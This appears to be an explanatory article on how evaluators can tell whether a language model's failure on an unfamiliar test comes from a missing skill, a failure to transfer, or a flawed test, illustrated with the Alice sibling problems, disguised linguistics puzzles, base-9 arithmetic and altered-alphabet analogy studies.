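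An evaluator can create some overlap by describing the inputs more coarsely. If the description records only which two numbers to add, "20 + 6" and "twenty plus six" count as the same input. But then the drop moves to the middle term, although no correct answer has changed. The breakdown therefore depends on the chosen description as well as on the shift. Cai and colleagues found something similar when they compared two models that classify land use from satellite images, using each model's internal description of the images. An ordinary model lost 7.4 points on newer images, none of them in the middle term. A model trained to give old and new images similar internal descriptions lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 were in the middle term.

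### Disguised puzzles

The familiar test may also be too easy. If a model can answer some questions from memory, its score drops when memory no longer helps, even if its reasoning works equally well on both tests. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LINGOLY-TOO*, using 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives translated words or sentences from a language the students are unlikely to know, and they must work out the rules to translate more. A model that already knows Welsh can solve a Welsh problem without working out the rules.

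Khouja and colleagues disguise each language by swapping its letters consistently, in up to six ways per problem. The swaps must preserve any pattern that the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after *e* or *i* and "-suz" after *o* or *u*. The swaps may exchange one pair of vowels for the other but must not split a pair, because that would make the rule much harder to find. The leading models scored about 59% on the original problems, and the best score on the disguised ones was GPT-5's 48%.

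This drop measures reliance on prior knowledge only if the disguise doesn't make the puzzles harder in some other way. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved every problem, though one found the disguised versions slightly harder. Khouja and colleagues also gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, half of whom received disguised versions. Scores averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. The participants spoke only English, so they had little knowledge of the languages for the disguise to hide, and most of the 5.7-point difference probably came from the disguise making the puzzles harder. This estimate is rough because only half of the participants did better than random guessing.

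On the same six puzzles, the language models' scores dropped by an average of 8.6 points according to the paper's main text and 12.8 according to its appendix. If the disguise affects models as it affects people, it alone could account for about two-fifths to two-thirds of that drop. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost only 5.8 points, about the same as the human participants. There is little sign that these models were relying on prior knowledge, at least on these puzzles.

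Comparisons between languages are better evidence that the models used prior knowledge. Disguising the spelling lowered scores by nearly 60 points on problems in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, and among the harder problems the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. If strange spelling were the only cause, scores should fall about as much for a rare language as for Japanese. Khouja and colleagues also removed the clues from the problems, so that reasoning could not solve them. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without the clues.

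Memorised answers don't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell on five problems that the organisers had not yet published. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on these fell from 25% to 20%. Scores may also fall because the disguise breaks words into fragments that models handle badly. Khouja and colleagues tested this by making one model, Aya 23 35B, read the words letter by letter, which did not improve its score. But that model solved only 5% of the disguised questions to begin with, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

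Newer models do much better on puzzles of this kind. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad problems, which were confidential until the contest. The official jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 79.5 points, where 70 earned a gold medal. Sánchez and colleagues found that the strongest models knew something of the languages, but not enough to explain their success.

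They also ran a competition for small models, where their own best entry scored 9.4 and the winning team scored 19.8 with the same model. The most successful teams shared several changes to how they ran their models, such as relaxing a setting that discourages repeated characters and extracting the final answer more carefully. An evaluator who saw only the 9.4 could easily have blamed the model's reasoning for points it lost because of how it was run.

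### From one unfamiliar test to another

If a model had a general ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs, its result on one OOD test would help predict its results on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2026), using a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models with up to about 30 billion parameters on a few examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others.

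Models that are better at the task tend to do better on every version of it, so raw scores would rise and fall together for an uninteresting reason. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect. At many points $t$ during training, they recorded the model's score on the familiar test, $s_t$, and on each unfamiliar test $d$, $s_{d,t}$. They fitted a curve $f_d$ that predicts the unfamiliar score from the familiar one, and kept what was left over:

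$$e_{d,t} = s_{d,t} - f_d(s_t)$$

A positive value means that the model did better on test $d$ than expected from its score on the familiar test. The correlation between the leftovers for two tests is a *partial correlation*, which measures whether scores on the two tests rise and fall together after controlling for the score on the familiar test.

The correlations between tests followed no consistent pattern. For SNLI and PAWS, the partial correlation was 0.78 in the model SmolLM 3B and −0.86 in OLMo2 7B, even though both models had trained on the same dataset. Larger models were no more consistent than small ones. Scores also varied widely within a single model. OPT 30B averaged 86.0% on one unfamiliar test but 49.7% on PAWS, which is built from sentences with scrambled words and where guessing gives 50%. An evaluator who had run only one of these tests would have concluded that the model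 generalises well or not at all, depending on the test.

The correlations track how scores fluctuate while a model trains, so they don't directly show whether a finished model that passes one test will pass another. They also cover only one task and depend on how well the curves fit. SmolLM 3B, a newer model, had higher average correlations than an OPT model of similar size, so results may be becoming more consistent across tests. For the models in this study, though, failure on one unfamiliar test was a poor predictor of the result on another.

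## Which control tasks show that the basic skills are intact?

A *control task* keeps most of the original test but isolates one skill that the test requires. For the addition model, one control is to ask which number "twenty" stands for, and another is to ask for 20 + 6. Passing both suggests that a failure on "twenty plus six" is a transfer failure, unless the model lacks a skill that neither control tests.

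### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built a set of controls around one short problem. It begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and then asks "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

The study tested dozens of language models, most released in 2023 and 2024, on four versions of the problem, each with a different family: 3 brothers and 6 sisters, 4 brothers and 2 sisters, 1 brother and 4 sisters, and 4 brothers and 1 sister. The reasoning is the same each time, so a model that understands the problem should do about equally well on all four.

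Each model answered each version at least 30 times under each of several prompts. When the models were free to reason before answering, the best averages were 58.9% for GPT-4o, 50.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 48.0% for GPT-4. Most of the others averaged well below 40%, and many were close to zero. Accuracy also varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was nearly always right when the family had 4 brothers and 1 sister, but almost never when it had 1 brother and 4 sisters. The usual wrong answer was M, which leaves Alice out.

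Test artefacts don't seem to explain this. Nezhurina and colleagues got the same behaviour when they dropped their instructions on how to format the answer, and most answers were far shorter than the length limit. They then looked for missing skills with three controls, which keep the opening sentence and change the question:

| Question | Answer | What it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Knowing that Alice is female and that sisters share their brothers |
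| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and carrying out an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl, and adding |

With 60 trials per version, most models scored close to 100% on all three controls, and the swings between versions mostly disappeared. Even Command R+, which never solved the original problem, did well. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models can perform all the basic operations but fail because they don't recognise the same structure in each version, which would make this a transfer failure.

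### The operation that no control covers

None of the controls requires a model to take the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters, as the original problem does. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge this omission when they describe the question about the total number of girls, but not when they draw their conclusion. A model that lacked only this skill would pass all three controls and answer M on the original, as many of the models did.

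Another weakness of the question about Alice's sister is that a model can answer it correctly by copying the number of brothers from the opening sentence. The question is meant to test whether the model knows that Alice is female, since a male Alice would be one more brother. A model that passes this control by copying would still fail the original question, where copying the number of sisters gives the wrong answer, M.

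The swings are better evidence that some models can do the step that seemed to be missing. GPT-4 could hardly have been right so often about one family if it could never count Alice as one of her brother's sisters, and Nezhurina and colleagues found correct reasoning behind the strongest models' correct answers. There is no such evidence for Command R+, so a capability deficit may still explain its failures. Whether GPT-4 has the capability also depends on how "capability" is defined. Harding and Sharadin might say that it doesn't, because none of the prompts made it reliable across all four families.

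A control can also supply a cue that the original lacks. An earlier version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), tested a variant stating that Alice is female, which the word "she" already conveys. Average success rose, especially for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The models could work out Alice's sex, since they had counted her as a girl when the question was about girls. Presumably the word "girls" prompted them to do so, and the original problem had no similar cue.

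Sometimes a control task gives a mixed result. NuminaMath-7B, a small model that won a mathematics competition for AI systems in 2024, scored close to zero on the original problem. It did better on the control task of counting the girls, but its success rate varied widely depending on the numbers used. Nezhurina and colleagues still count its basic skills as intact, although they treat such variation on the original problem as a sign that something is wrong.

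### How much the swings reveal

The four families may not be equally difficult. GPT-4 did best when Alice had one sister. GPT-4o, when told that Alice is female, was nearly always right with one or two sisters and much worse with four or six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 100% on every family except the one with six sisters. Four versions are too few to establish a pattern, but Alice may be easier to overlook when she has many sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues consider the problem easy for adults and arguably for children. But they report no test of people, who might make the same mistake.

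The models' settings probably made the swings wider. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment and picks one at random. A setting called *temperature*, $T$, changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Nezhurina and colleagues used a temperature of $T = 0.1$, which raises every probability to the tenth power. If an answer depended on a single choice, a model that gave the right answer a 60% probability would produce it 98% of the time, and one that gave it 40% would produce it only 2% of the time. A model that was unsure about two families could therefore score almost perfectly on one and almost zero on the other. Real answers involve many choices, and the team found the same main pattern at other settings, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, at such a low temperature, a score near zero doesn't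 prove that a model has no grasp of the problem, and a model that scores near 100% on a control may still be somewhat unsure.

### Later models on the Alice problems

The Alice problem has been public since May 2024, so later models may have trained on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, did well on the original but much worse on a close variant that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into Sonnet's training data, and they reproduced the pattern by training a small model on Alice problems.

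They therefore tested later models on other variants. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends who all know one another. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, got 58.8% of these right. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's kind of reasoning, got 0.3%, although it scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter version got 10.7% on the friends problem. When a model does so much worse than a smaller version, an evaluator should read its answers before concluding that its reasoning is at fault.

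OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, while the largest ordinary models stayed below 20%. But on a wordy puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues, o3-mini's success rate fell from above 90% when Alice had one female colleague to below 10% when she had six.

The newest models in the study came out in 2025. Today's leading models are far stronger, and one that can earn a gold-medal score at the linguistics olympiad could probably answer the questions about Alice's family easily. The results are more useful as an example of how to interpret controls than as a guide to what current models can do.

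### Did the model understand the new rules?

Earlier work used controls to check whether models had understood their instructions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task that models did well. For instance, they asked for sums in base 9, where 10 comes straight after 8 and 15 + 16 is 32. A model might fail because it ignores the new rule and keeps working in base 10. To detect this, they added a *counterfactual comprehension check*, a simpler question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For base 9, they gave the model a number and asked for the next one.

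GPT-4, told to think step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It passed the comprehension check 90% of the time, so misunderstanding base 9 is unlikely to explain the 60-point drop. Claude 1.3's result is harder to interpret. It got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right but passed the check only 47.5% of the time, so it may not have understood base 9.

Like the Alice controls, the check leaves out part of the task. Adding 5 and 6 in base 9 means splitting eleven into one nine and two ones, and a model can count upwards without being able to do that. Wu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on intuition to design the checks, and that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average.

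In base 8, which is common in computing, a single worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example is too little to teach a new number system, so GPT-4 could probably already add in base 8. In base 9, one example raised accuracy only to 48.1%, and it took 16 to reach 88.4%. This slower improvement is weaker evidence of an existing skill, since GPT-4 may have learned some of it from the examples.

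Another task shows about as clear a transfer failure as a control task can reveal, because the check covered almost everything the model needed. GPT-4 read a description of where three objects stood, given in compass directions, and had to provide their coordinates. On an ordinary map, it placed all three correctly 98% of the time. When the researchers turned the map upside down, this fell to 9%, even though GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly every time it was asked. It had both skills but didn't combine them. Google's PaLM-2 scored 91% on the same upside-down maps, so they weren't too hard for models of that period.

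### When the question gets in the way

Other controls keep the skill the same and change how a model has to show it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes this approach from child psychology. Auxiliary task demands are features of a test that make it harder for reasons unrelated to the skill it is meant to measure. For example, turning sums into stories changes the task demands even if the arithmetic stays the same, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

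Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One task was to recognise that "Rachelle had bought that chair" is grammatical and that the same sentence ending in "chairs" isn't. In the high-demand version, the researchers asked the model which of the two sentences was more grammatical. In the low-demand version, they only checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The models generally did better in the low-demand version. Those in the Pythia and OLMo families did no better than chance when asked the question.

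For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the *demand gap* between the two versions as

$$\log\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{high}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}}$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy under low or high demands. A model that scores 80% on the easier format and 50% on the harder one has a gap of about 1.4. The gap generally shrank as models grew, though it stayed fairly flat in the Pythia family. It also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, went through training. A demanding format therefore tends to penalise weaker models most, and can make them seem to lack skills that they have.

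An easier format can also overstate a model's ability. Hu and Frank used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as a chair and a coat that cost $13 together, where the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat seems to cost $3, but it costs $1.50. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers, small models slightly favoured the correct one, but they favoured answers that were neither much more strongly. The comparison shows that the models didn't favour the tempting answer, but it doesn't show that they could work out the price.

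### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a widely discussed paper, included no controls for answer length. The researchers gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They made the puzzles harder by adding pieces, and compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3.

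On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero, which Shojaee and colleagues interpreted as a shared fundamental limitation.

A reply appeared the same month. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributes the collapse to the tests. It argues that the longest solutions exceeded output limits, that some puzzles were impossible, and that solution length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

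The Tower of Hanoi shows why length matters. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the whole list with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. The score falls even though accuracy per move stays the same. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and the full list may not fit within a model's output limit.

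These objections aren't equally strong. A zero on an impossible puzzle is clearly a test artefact, because a grading program that looks for a valid list of moves will reject every answer. A zero is also an artefact if the limit cuts off a correct solution. Slips that accumulate over thousands of moves are harder to classify. They don't show that a model misunderstands the puzzle, but they matter to anyone who wants it to carry out a long procedure. None of the objections shows that the models would have solved the hardest puzzles under fairer conditions.

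*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting solutions in more than one form. For example, a model could write a short program that prints the moves instead of listing them all itself. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a correct program might come from memory. Nezhurina and colleagues avoid the problem of length by using variants that all take the same few steps.

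### What each cause predicts

Testing people can help identify a faulty test. If capable people also fail under the same rules and limits, the test may be broken or just very hard. For example, few people could write out 32,767 moves without a mistake. If people do well, the test is probably sound, but their success doesn't explain why the model failed.

The table gives the results to expect when a failure has a single cause. A *skill control* tests one required skill by itself, while a *format control* tests the same ability in a different form. Capability deficits and transfer failures differ most clearly on the skill controls, but only if those controls cover every required skill. The three Alice controls don't test the step of placing Alice among her brother's sisters, so a model should score high on all three whichever cause explains its failure.

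| Cause | Original test | Skill controls | Format control | People on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability deficit | Low on all versions that need the missing skill | Low on the missing skill, high on the others | Still low | High, if they have the skill |
| Transfer failure | Low, and perhaps uneven across equivalent versions | High on every skill | Often higher, if the new form is more familiar | High |
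| Goal misgeneralization | Low where the two goals conflict, with errors that fit the unintended goal | High when the goal is clear | Low if the two goals still conflict | High, if they understand the intended goal |
| Test artefact | Low, whatever the model's ability | High, unless the controls share the fault | High once the fault is gone | Low, if the same fault affects them |

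## Did models fail altered-alphabet puzzles because they could not count?

Researchers can disagree about the cause of a failure even after running careful controls. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved letter-string puzzles better than university students. Other researchers then changed the alphabet, and the scores of GPT-3 and its successors fell sharply. Webb and his co-authors thought the models failed because the altered puzzles also required counting, which the models did poorly. Their critics thought the models could solve only puzzles like those in their training data. A third possibility is that the models could not transfer their skill to the unfamiliar alphabet.

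### Letter-string puzzles

A *letter-string analogy* shows how one string of letters changes and asks for the same change to another string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. But i j k e also fits a rule, "replace the last letter with e", so the "correct" answer is the one people tend to prefer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles to study analogy because they require very little background knowledge.

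Webb, Holyoak and Lu used six kinds of change in their puzzles: moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter, replacing a letter that was out of place, and sorting a jumbled string. They gave the puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 did better overall. Since nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically on this task, they concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

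### Shuffled letters and symbols

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles online. They opened each puzzle with a shuffled alphabet that began x y l k w b f z and continued with t n j r q a, and they moved letters two steps along it instead of one. For example, if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r becomes t n j a.

The 121 student participants did about as well on these puzzles as on the originals. GPT-3, which attempted 50 puzzles of each kind, scored below 10% on four of the six kinds. It did better on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which use only letters already in the string and so don't require finding a new one in the shuffled alphabet. Hodel and West attributed GPT-3's earlier success to the training data, but the pattern fits the counting explanation equally well, because a model that counts badly would also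 struggle to find the letter two places along.

They checked whether GPT-3 could handle the shuffled alphabet when letters moved only one step. They set a lenient standard, counting it as a pass if GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, but GPT-3 still failed on the puzzles that move a letter backwards.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet more gradually by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of 10 symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people, rejecting four of the people for inattention. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones and worst on symbols.

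The contrast is clear only for simple puzzles. Harder puzzles had up to three further differences between the strings, such as doubling every letter or reversing the order. With three differences, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, and changing the alphabet had little effect on either score. The journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), limits its claim to GPT models.

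### GPT-4 with and without code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that to solve a puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, a model has to convert letters into their positions in that alphabet, which requires accurate counting. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short computer programs.

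In one puzzle, q a h v became q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a program that looked up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. The program returned 12, 13, 14, 15 for q a h v and 12, 13, 14, 17 for q a h m, so the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 then moved f two places and answered k w b t, which is correct.

GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without code, far fewer than people did. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The comparison group was 99 people who attempted one-step puzzles and 97 others who attempted two-step puzzles. An earlier version by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) reports that GPT-4 attempted 600 puzzles without code and 120 with it. Even with code, it still got 50 of the 120 wrong, an accuracy of 58%.

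Some of the 50 errors support the counting explanation. On ten puzzles, GPT-4 had to extend a string with a letter two steps along, and it got nine wrong. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the step and treated it as one instead of two. It did use code on the puzzle it got right. But 34 of the errors were on puzzles that required replacing a misplaced letter or sorting a string, where knowing the letters' positions helped less. GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles with a misplaced letter, although 16 of those answers followed some other valid rule.

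In this earlier version, the two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in access to code. The researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer. They gave no such instruction to GPT-4 with code, which usually reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4 with code might have done better because of the reasoning, the different prompt or the code.

The 2025 paper adds two comparisons that address part of this problem. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 reason step by step without code, it improved somewhat but still did worse than both people and GPT-4 with code. When they told the version that could run code not to do so, its accuracy was 22.5%, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4's. Step-by-step reasoning therefore explains only part of the gain, and most of it seems to come from running code.

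Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate counting, because the program both found each letter's position and turned a strange sequence of letters into a familiar sequence of numbers. A model that counted perfectly but struggled with unfamiliar sequences would have benefited too.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge the second job, which they call *re-representation*, and compare it to the way people solve a new problem by relating it to one they know. They also point out that GPT-4 converted the letters without being told to. But *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* had recommended letter strings as a good test of this capacity. On that view, the program did part of what the puzzle was supposed to test, even if using it was GPT-4's idea.

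### Does finding the next letter require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell argue that the puzzles don't require counting. A person can see that f comes after b in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. To test whether the models could do this too, Lewis and Mitchell showed each model an altered alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues had used similar comprehension checks for base 9.

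GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time. It named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when the shuffling had moved one of the two letters, and every time otherwise. The older models were less reliable. GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly in only 75% of the cases where a letter had moved, so some of its puzzle failures may come from a missing skill.

Webb and colleagues' own check seems to contradict this. They asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, using distances of up to two places in either direction, and only 10.8% of its answers were right. Random guessing among those distances would have scored at least 20%, so GPT-4 was probably making a systematic mistake.

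The two results are compatible because measuring the distance between letters is a different task from finding a letter's neighbour. A solver can complete a one-step puzzle without counting, by noticing that the new letter comes right after the old one and then finding the letter that comes right after the last letter of the other string. A two-step puzzle comes closer to requiring a count. Poor counting is therefore a better explanation for failures on Hodel and West's puzzles than for failures on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest ones, which used single steps.

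The failures on symbol alphabets are even harder to explain by an inability to count. The models did worst on symbols, even though these alphabets had 10 symbols instead of 26 letters, which should make counting easier. The simple symbol puzzles only moved one symbol a single step forward or back, and GPT-4 had passed every check on these alphabets.

The models' wrong answers also suggest a cause other than miscounting. Lewis and Mitchell read a sample of about 160 wrong answers from each of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and found that some followed the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. A model that miscounts should give a nearby letter in the new alphabet. Using the old alphabet is more like continuing to add in base 10 after being told to use base 9.

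### Number grids with a moved blank

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle that involves no alphabet. In a *digit matrix*, the solver fills in the blank in a three-by-three grid of numbers. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a blank, the missing number is 6. The blank had always been in the bottom right corner, and they moved it to random positions.

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the researchers moved the blank in the grids. People did slightly better with the blank moved, scoring 77.1% compared with 71.5% (301 took part, and the researchers excluded one). Moving the blank adds no obvious need to count, so poor counting can't be a general explanation for GPT-4's failures on altered puzzles. GPT-4 could evidently find the patterns, since it beat people on the original grids. It could also say where the blank was in all nine positions the researchers tried.

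This looks like a transfer failure, though the evidence has gaps. All nine checks used the same very easy grid, and a model that found the blank only 72% of the time would pass all nine about once in 20 tries. When the blank comes early in the grid, the solver may have to apply a rule in reverse, such as working out what comes before 4 and 5. People had no trouble with this, but it may be harder for a model that writes its answer immediately, and the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer.

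Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4, which scored 79.2%, so strange characters alone are evidently not the obstacle. However, the symbols had no order, so these grids left out every rule that depends on the order of the digits. The letter puzzles require the solver to use the order of the letters.

### Children, adults and four models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave simple letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, running each model 55 times. All of them were given five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet and in a list of 12 symbols. The models received the Greek letters as words, such as "alpha" and "beta".

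| Average score | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

To see whether the models lacked a basic skill, Stevenson and colleagues gave them a *next-previous letter task*, which showed each alphabet and asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, although its puzzle scores fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did well in the ordinary and Greek alphabets, although its puzzle scores fell by 22 points from the first to the second. Both results point to a transfer failure. Llama 3.1 did badly on the task in the symbol alphabet, so a missing skill could explain its low score on the symbol puzzles.

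A second control, the *rule-check task*, used puzzles with one rule each. For example, if d changes to c, what does h change to? The models could apply every rule in the ordinary alphabet. With symbols, they could still repeat a character, which doesn't require knowing the order, but all had trouble moving back one place or forward two. Claude 3.5 could name the symbol before another one when asked directly, but struggled to apply the same relation in a puzzle. Moving back one place involves no more counting than moving forward one place, so counting doesn't explain why moving back was harder.

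Models can struggle to move backwards even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on three-letter strings. After two worked examples, both could mostly solve puzzles where the last letter moves forward. When the first letter moved back instead, one of the models, a Gemma model, got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that models are better at finding the next letter than the previous one because they are trained to predict what comes next.

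Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to 10 word fragments, which left no room to reason. They also showed each model all its earlier puzzles and answers before each new puzzle, to give it the same chance to learn as people had. This helped in most cases, but in a smaller follow-up, Llama 3.1 scored 20% on symbols with the earlier puzzles in view and 43% without them, so part of its low score probably came from how the test was run.

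The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) presents these results as evidence of a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning, and calls the four systems "today's leading AI models". All four came out in 2024, and the experiment tested only their immediate answers. Under those conditions, they did handle a new alphabet less flexibly than eight-year-olds.

### Telling counting apart from an unfamiliar order

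A better test would change how familiar the order is while keeping the amount of counting the same. Stevenson and colleagues came close to this in another follow-up, where they rearranged their symbols into the order of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters on computers. Models have probably seen this order many times. The list was just as long and the puzzles used the same rules, so the counting should have been no easier.

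Claude 3.5's score on symbols rose from 40% to 72%, the same as its score in Greek, and Gemma 2's rose from 4% to 36%. For these two models, much of the difficulty evidently came from the unfamiliar order. GPT-4o stayed at 60%, and Llama 3.1 rose only from 20% to 28%, which is within the margin of error. The follow-up was small, but it suggests that scores dropped for different reasons in different models.

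The opposite test would keep the order unfamiliar and change the length of the alphabet. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan have models count repeated symbols until they fail, which shows how far each can count. An evaluator could then make one alphabet well within a model's counting limit and another well beyond it. If the model solved puzzles only with the short alphabet, counting would be the likely cause of its failures with the long one. If it failed with both, counting would not be enough to explain the failure. The prompt and the amount of reasoning allowed would have to stay the same.

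Printing each letter's position next to it would be less informative, because it would remove the need to count and also supply a familiar sequence of numbers, as GPT-4's program did.

If unfamiliar order is the cause, the model may lack a general idea of "next", or it may have one and not use it. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such an idea in Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy on letter strings fell as the alphabet differed more from the one it had memorised. According to Stevenson and colleagues, the study found that concepts such as "antonym" have a consistent internal form across tasks, but "next" and "previous" do not. Llama may therefore have learned separately what comes next in each familiar list. That would make its failure a capability deficit, though one unrelated to counting. GPT-4, by contrast, could name the next letter in alphabets it had never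 seen.

### Models that reason before answering

None of the studies in this dispute tested a model trained to reason at length. Lewis and Mitchell left such models out because they wanted to check claims about what models can do with a simple prompt.

Counting is much less of a problem for newer models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models a letter-counting task, with 3,000 attempts in each condition. They answered correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. If GPT-4 failed because it counted poorly, models like these should solve shuffled puzzles without running code. They probably can, given Claude Opus 4.8's gold-medal score on the much harder linguistics olympiad problems.

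Even if models that reason at length solved these puzzles, their success would not show why GPT-4 failed. Such a model can count the letters, but it can also write out their positions as numbers or notice that its first answer used the wrong alphabet. To find out which of these matters, an evaluator would need to test the same model with and without reasoning, on alphabets that vary separately in length and familiarity. Reading the reasoning would also help, because a model can reach a correct answer through an unintended rule. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) found that accuracy alone can substantially overestimate how well models reason about abstract puzzles presented as text.

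## How can tests separate missing parts from a failure to combine them?

Many tasks combine steps that a model could also do separately. If the addition model can read number words and can add, but still fails on "twenty plus six", that is a transfer failure, unless combining the two steps is itself a skill the model never learned. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts *compositional generalization*, and they tested neural networks for it well before chatbots became popular.

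### New combinations of familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language. A network has to translate each command into a list of actions, so "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly.

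Lake and Baroni then trained networks on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. It might have been producing the right actions but stopping too early, so they gave it the correct length of each answer. Accuracy rose to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explains a good part of the failure. But the network still got only 22.8% of the 48-action commands right.

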